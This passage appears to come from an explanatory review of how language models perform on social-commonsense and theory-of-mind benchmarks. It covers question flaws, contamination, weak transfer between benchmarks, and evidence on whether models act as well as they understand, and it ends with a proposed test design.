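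Balepur and colleagues instead had language models check the writing against 19 rules that educators use for exam questions, such as clear wording and plausible wrong answers. The ten models averaged 97% on Social IQa questions that broke at most one rule and 79% on those that broke two or more. The combined average of 80% implies that roughly nine in ten questions, or more, broke at least two rules.

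This count is much higher than Mousavi and colleagues' because it includes minor faults. The automatic judges also agreed only moderately with human experts (kappas around 0.5). The well-written questions may be easier for reasons other than their wording. Even so, 97% is so high that Social IQa can hardly distinguish good models except on questions where the marked answer is debatable.

A model that improves on those questions is agreeing more often with a group of crowdworkers. People disagree about common sense, especially in social matters, and the answer marked correct is the one most of a small group of workers preferred. A model that predicts majorities well can therefore outscore a typical person without understanding Quinn any better than that person does.

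### Memorised answers

A model may also have seen the questions and answers in training. Sap and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model's training data included part of BIG-Bench, a collection of tests that contains Social IQa's development set. They conclude that without more information about the data, nobody can infer near-human ability from GPT-4's 79%.

Balepur and colleagues searched the web for exact copies of questions. The ten models correctly answered every Social IQa question for which the search found a copy, compared with 80% of the rest. But there were evidently very few of these questions, since they left the overall average almost unchanged, and the search tool misses many copies. The result is consistent with memorisation, though it doesn't show how much of the score memorisation explains.

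Wrong labels offer another way to look for it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, studied seven other benchmarks with 114 models. For each question they fitted a curve for the probability that a model of overall ability θ gives the marked answer:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The lower limit c allows for guessing, and d is the probability that an extremely able model chooses the marked answer. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Normally d is close to 1, but if the marked answer is wrong, stronger models choose it less often, and a curve with d set to 0 fits better. According to a panel of language models, 95% of the 200 questions this method flagged most strongly had wrong labels.

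One model chose the marked answer, which was wrong, on 78% of the flagged questions, while similar models did so on 38%. The first model had probably learned these answers from leaked questions or from training aimed too closely at the benchmark.

Nobody has published this analysis for Social IQa. The calculated scores suggest something similar, since GPT-4 scored about eight points higher than o1-preview on flawed questions but slightly lower on sound ones. However, rounding could account for most of the eight-point gap, and not every flawed question has a wrong label.

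### From one benchmark to another

If training on a benchmark teaches common sense, it should also improve performance on other tests of common sense. In *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, Kejriwal and Shen (2020) trained a separate version of a RoBERTa-based system on each of five benchmarks and tested every version on all five.

| Trained on | Score on Social IQa (%) |
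|---|---|
| Social IQa | 76.9 |
| aNLI (explanations for events) | 53.1 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 51.5 |
| PIQA (everyday objects) | 51.0 |
| CycIC (general reasoning) | 49.3 |

Their measure of the damage is the share of the original score that the system loses:

loss = (score with matching training − score with other training) / score with matching training

For Social IQa, the loss ranged from 31% to 36%. The system's score stayed above the 33% expected from guessing, so some of what it learned did transfer. Training on Social IQa also transferred relatively well to other benchmarks. It gave the best scores on aNLI (68.8%) and CycIC (50.8%) of any training on a different benchmark, though training on each benchmark's own data gave far higher scores (81.9% and 81.1%).

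Sap and colleagues' earlier success with COPA and Winograd does not contradict this, because they trained BERT further on each type of question before testing it. Training on Social IQa therefore only had to provide a good starting point. Kejriwal and Shen tested their system without this further training.

They suspect that the system learned patterns peculiar to each benchmark. This is likely, but the score also drops on Social IQa because the benchmarks test different knowledge. Knowing how to remove soap scum from a shower door, which one PIQA question asks about, does little to help a model infer how Carson feels when someone fetches his tools. People do well on both benchmarks because they have learned about both physical tasks and other people's feelings.

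In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the situation from HellaSwag's questions or replaced it with meaningless filler text, and about 68% of models' answers stayed the same. A language model used to annotate the questions found that 85% had utterly implausible wrong options. RoBERTa could therefore learn from HellaSwag to recognise badly written endings, but that skill is of little use on Social IQa, where many of the wrong answers are good answers to another question.

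## How current models handle fuller social situations

A Social IQa question describes one short situation and has one correct answer. A model that has learned that people are usually happy to win a contest can answer many questions about winners. It needs more than that when a winner dreads a friend's jealousy, is glad for her team but sorry to have missed the individual prize, or feels nothing about the result because she hasn't heard it yet. Even a correct account of a winner's feelings doesn't determine what a friend should say to her.

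### Atypical, mixed and hidden feelings

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) turned 46 kinds of task, most based on psychological tests, into 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. They tested 22 models, from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max (late 2025).

Several of the tasks go beyond typical reactions:

- **Typical.** Xiaoming sees the class dog, smiles and jumps about. The correct explanation is that he saw his favourite animal.
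- **Atypical.** Xiaomei wins a singing competition but lowers her head and grips the hem of her clothes. She is worried that her good friend will be jealous or disappointed.
- **Mixed.** Li Xiao's team wins an academic competition and her teammate also gets the best paper award. She is happy for him and sad that she didn't get an individual award.
- **Hidden.** A teacher reads out the mistakes in Yifan's essay, and he laughs along with the class. His true feeling is sadness.

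Most results on the emotion tasks fell between 80% and 95%, and Tong and colleagues do not single out atypical reactions as difficult for models. Before the final corrections, two human annotators agreed on 99% of the typical questions and 95% of the atypical ones, so atypical reactions were only slightly harder for people.

This comparison is less informative than it seems, because the story in both cases already includes the reaction. The model is told that Xiaomei looks uncomfortable and has to explain why. A high score doesn't show that the model would have predicted her discomfort, which is harder for a system that has learned typical reactions.

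The models did much worse on some apparently simpler tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but 62% on the See-Know task, which tests whether a model understands that a character's knowledge and behaviour depend on what they have perceived. On questions about what someone sees from another position, the median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many models must therefore have systematically chosen particular wrong answers, perhaps the view from their own position.

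Children usually learn these skills in the opposite order. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that models have a "simulated ToM" based on patterns in text. The order alone is weak evidence, since a system that learns from text rather than sight could well acquire genuine abilities in a different order. The See-Know result matters more, because a person's feelings often depend on what they have seen.

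GPT-5.1 wrote most of the test's questions and drafted their answers, which people then checked and corrected. This may have helped it on hidden emotions, where the two annotators initially agreed on only 86% of the questions. But it also drafted the See-Know questions and still did badly on them. The prompt told all models to answer without reasoning, so they might do better if they could work through who saw what.

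### Ranking possible responses

*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to judge behaviour as well as explain it. Each of the benchmark's 137 questions describes a situation, usually in a Chinese setting, and gives three responses to rank from best to worst. An answer counts only if the whole order is right, so guessing would score about 17%.

The five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus) averaged 75.1%, compared with 70.4% for 14 university-educated native Chinese speakers. The table shows some of the eleven areas.

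| Area | Models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Using emotional information | 95.6 | 82.7 |
| Managing relationships | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Understanding unstated needs and feelings | 80.6 | 81.5 |
| Moral judgement | 71.7 | 73.2 |
| Communication | 42.8 | 51.8 |

Every model scored lowest on communication, the only area in which people did significantly better. The two best models overall, Gemini and GPT-5.5, had the lowest communication scores, while Claude had the highest communication score and the lowest overall.

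There were only 12 communication questions, though, and the average model got about five right, compared with about six for the average person. People also scored lowest on communication, and the experts who reviewed the benchmark gave these questions the lowest marks for clear wording and reliable answers. Models usually got a question right in all three runs or wrong in all three. Qi and colleagues see this as a sign of systematic failure, but they had set the models to choose the most probable output each time, so consistent answers were likely anyway.

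Individual errors reveal more than the average. One question about a first meeting included bowing at 180 degrees as an option. All the models and people identified the best response, and 10 of the 14 people ranked the bow last. GPT-5.5 and Claude ranked it second every time, and GPT-5.5 explained it as a sign of politeness. Both models seem to have applied the usually sound rule that bowing is polite to a bow so extreme that it would more likely alarm a new acquaintance.

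Qwen and Gemini answered every question about nonverbal communication correctly, while GPT-5.5 and Claude got them all wrong. On conversations with several turns, Claude answered every question correctly and Qwen answered none correctly. Each skill had about two questions, so these differences may not hold up in a larger test, but they suggest that the models do not all share the same weakness.

### Two former colleagues

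Ranking prepared responses is easier than thinking of one. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires models to take part in a scene. A language model wrote the benchmark's 5,702 scenarios, and people checked them.

In one scenario, Alex and Jamie used to work at the same technology company. Alex left three years ago to start a business, which has just raised a large round of funding. Jamie stayed and became a middle manager, and the company is now reorganising his department. When they meet at a café, Jamie congratulates Alex, then mentions that three people have left his department, that he has worked three weekends in a row, and that he was answering emails at 2 a.m. the other day. The model has to reply as Alex.

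It does so in three steps:

1. **Mental states.** It chooses the most relevant of seven categories (emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and indirect meaning) and writes what Alex infers about himself and Jamie.
2. **Plan.** It works out how Alex should respond, and may revise the plan.
3. **Response.** It writes one to three sentences of speech, with any actions in brackets.

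Knowing that Jamie is tired and uneasy is useful, but it doesn't determine how Alex should respond. Alex could sympathise, ask whether Jamie wants to leave, or offer him a job. A job might solve Jamie's problem, but it might also make him his friend's employee just when he is comparing their careers. The right choice depends on what both of them want from the friendship.

At least three people compared each pair of responses. They could prefer either one or call both good or both poor, and they had to explain their judgement. The 15 models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, received 17,676 votes in total. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 ranked highest, with similar ratings, while smaller models such as Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b ranked near the bottom.

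All three raters agreed in 39% of cases, compared with 6% expected from random voting, and gave three different answers in 8%. Language models were poor substitutes for human raters on 152 comparisons that experts had labelled. Individual human raters matched the experts 84% of the time, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models did so 43–45% of the time.

### Whether acting is weaker than understanding

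Wang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck for current models "lies in acting, not understanding". Their main evidence comes from the raters' explanations. A language model extracted 51,203 judgements from these, and the researchers grouped them into 100 topics. Six of the ten most frequent concerned behaviour, such as whether a response moved a problem towards a solution, and most of the comments were negative.

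But 60 of the 100 topics concern behaviour, compared with 21 for mental states and 19 for playing the role, so six out of ten is what one would expect if behaviour were no more common among the top topics than among the rest. The large number of behaviour topics may itself reflect what raters like to discuss. Raters can easily notice and describe a clumsy job offer, but they may not comment on a slightly wrong inference about Jamie's pride. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a topic's frequency reflects both what raters pay attention to and where models fail.

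The instructions also encouraged raters to focus on behaviour, since they were to reward a correct analysis only if it led to a better response and to treat a correct but unhelpful one as a tie. Some topics classified as understanding describe actions, such as whether a response soothes the other person. Comments on mental states were also overwhelmingly negative, which does not fit the claim that models understand the situation and merely fail to act on it.

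The scenarios may also make understanding easier than acting. The description of the café scene states that Alex's success makes Jamie re-examine his own situation, that this is not jealousy, and that Alex is aware of the tension. The model can copy much of its analysis from the text, but it has to work out what to say on its own. There was often no obvious response, because the scenarios had to contain a real conflict with reasonable interests on both sides.

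Acting may well be the weaker skill, as *Social Arena* claims, but its counts of criticisms cannot establish this. A fairer test would judge the inference and the response separately against fixed standards, then count how often a correct inference comes with a poor response and how often a wrong inference comes with a good one.

### Choices that lead to a goal

*SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures results more directly. Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories in which the main character has a goal, such as escaping bullying. At each branch, the model chooses what the character says, and the story continues from there until the character succeeds or fails. A separate set of 2,493 questions tests whether the model can pick the line that shows a particular ability, such as persuasion or managing emotions.

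The 19 models in the main comparison came out between 2023 and early 2025 and include GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek-R1. Twenty graduate students provided the human scores, each on a small part of the benchmark. The table gives the best model score in each row.

| Test | People, average (%) | Best model (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved, Chinese | 61.8 | 47.1 | 14.7 |
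| Goals achieved, English | 55.2 | 45.7 | 9.5 |
| Abilities recognised, Chinese | 80.2 | 77.6 | 2.6 |
| Abilities recognised, English | 79.1 | 75.5 | 3.6 |

Part of this difference comes from the format, so it supports *Social Arena*'s conclusion less clearly than it seems to. One bad choice can make a character fail, so small differences add up over a story. The average story has about 9.5 possible plot lines and two options at each branch, which suggests about three choices per story. If all three had to be right, the Chinese results would mean that people chose correctly about 85% of the time and the best model about 78%. The English figures would be 82% and 77%. The gap per choice would then be seven points in Chinese and five in English, still larger than the gap for recognising abilities, but by much less.

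Success also depended on the type of goal. In the Chinese stories about cooperation, negotiation and helping, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 54% of the time and people 65%. The rates were 32% and 55% in stories about competition, and 28% and 51% in stories where the character harms others' interests. Models tended to choose friendly behaviour even when it made the character fail, while people adapted more to the goal.

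Some of this may be reluctance. Developers train models to be considerate, so a model that won't mislead a rival may still understand that misleading him would work. A test of goals can't distinguish reluctance from a failure to understand unless it also includes a question about which choice would succeed.

### From a belief to an action

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, examined the step from understanding to acting in its simplest form. One of their tests, SimpleToM, has three questions about each story: what a character knows, what the character will do, and whether that behaviour is reasonable. In an invented example, a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. She can't know that the milk is sour, so she will probably buy it, and doing so is reasonable.

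Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Each question has two options, so the last two scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model apparently predicted what people would do if they knew what the reader knows, even though it had just answered correctly that they don't.

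Saxena and colleagues compare two explanations. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or it may have the relevant knowledge and not use it consistently. They tried several kinds of help:

| Help given to Llama 3.1 | Behaviour correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9 |
| Brief extra training on a related question | 37.1 |
| Reminder of the character's mental state | 63.2 |
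| Solved example in the prompt | 66.0 |
| Reminder and extra training | 69.7 |

The model improved when given the reminder, which suggests that it already had much of what it needed. But the reminder also helps by identifying the fact that matters, and Saxena and colleagues caution that such a recovery doesn't prove the model had all the necessary knowledge beforehand.

The results on the questions about whether the behaviour was reasonable fit this explanation less well. The solved example that raised the behaviour score to 66.0% lowered the score on these questions from 26.2% to 14.0%. The combined results suggest that the reminder and extra training together raised this score to only about 34%. If the model had started to take the character's ignorance into account, both scores should have risen well above 50%.

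The study tested only three fairly small open-weight models (the others were Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b), so its results are weak evidence about the largest current ones. But it does show that a model can score near-perfectly on recognising mental states and still predict behaviour very poorly.

### Newer models in a simulated household

Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these studies. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, as the controller of a household robot. The benchmark has 750 scored episodes in which the robot sees the rooms, hears the residents and can speak, move and carry things.

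In many situations, the right response depends on a particular person's habits. If a resident putting on his shoes mentions that it is raining, a typical response is for a robot to bring him an umbrella. But if he said on an earlier morning that he cycles to work, the robot should bring his rain jacket, and if he drives, it may not need to bring anything.

Other episodes require the robot to act on what it has understood. In one, a small child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for some. A robot that explains the mistake and refuses still fails if it leaves the cup within her reach.

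Models generally used memories well but did less well at theory of mind, so they could have the relevant information from earlier in the week and still fail to work out what someone believed. All the leading models did worst on the set of episodes about several people, especially when those people's requests conflicted. Kim and colleagues created that set because models struggled with such requests in early tests, so low scores on it are partly by design, but they still show that the models of late 2026 had this difficulty.

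These episodes also involve finding objects, using tools and acting in time, so not every failure is social. Still, the pattern for memory and theory of mind resembles the one in *CogToM*, where models explained feelings well but had trouble tracking who had seen what.

### Uneven use or familiar patterns

On one reading of these results, models have real social understanding but use it unevenly. They can work out what a person knows or feels when asked directly, but often fail to when they have to predict or choose an action. Llama's improvement after a reminder supports this reading, as do the models' high scores in *NICE* for using emotional information.

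On the other reading, models reproduce patterns that hold in familiar cases. A story about a boy who laughs at his own mistakes resembles many others in which the laughter hides sadness, so a model can name the feeling without reasoning about him. The 180-degree bow and the drop in Llama's judgements after it saw a solved example both fit this reading. Chi and colleagues add that in most of their experiments, language models lacked the knowledge to judge accurately how typical an event is. Such a model would have trouble recognising when a usual reaction doesn't apply.

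High scores on more stories of the usual kind would fit both readings. A better test would use situations that follow no familiar pattern. Suppose the manager of an office gives a potted fern to anyone about to lose their job, and PersonY receives one. If PersonY hasn't heard of the custom, they will probably be pleased and put the fern on their desk. If a colleague has explained the custom, they will be alarmed and may start looking for work.

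The two readings predict different results when the model has to handle both versions:

| Question about the fern | Uneven use | Familiar patterns |
|---|---|---|
| What does PersonY believe and feel? | Mostly right | Often wrong |
| What will PersonY do? | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| What will PersonY do, after a general hint to consider what each person knows? | Mostly right | Still often wrong |

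The hint must not mention the fern or PersonY's belief, because either would supply the missing step. The test also needs matching stories about an ordinary gift, to check that the format isn't what confuses the model. If a model handled the fern as well as the ordinary gift, and changed its prediction whenever PersonY's knowledge changed, its success would be hard to explain by familiar patterns. It would be hard to credit a model with a general understanding of how beliefs lead to feelings and actions if it did well only with the ordinary gift. Researchers would have to invent new customs for each round of testing, because a model trained on the fern story might just learn to associate ferns with bad news.
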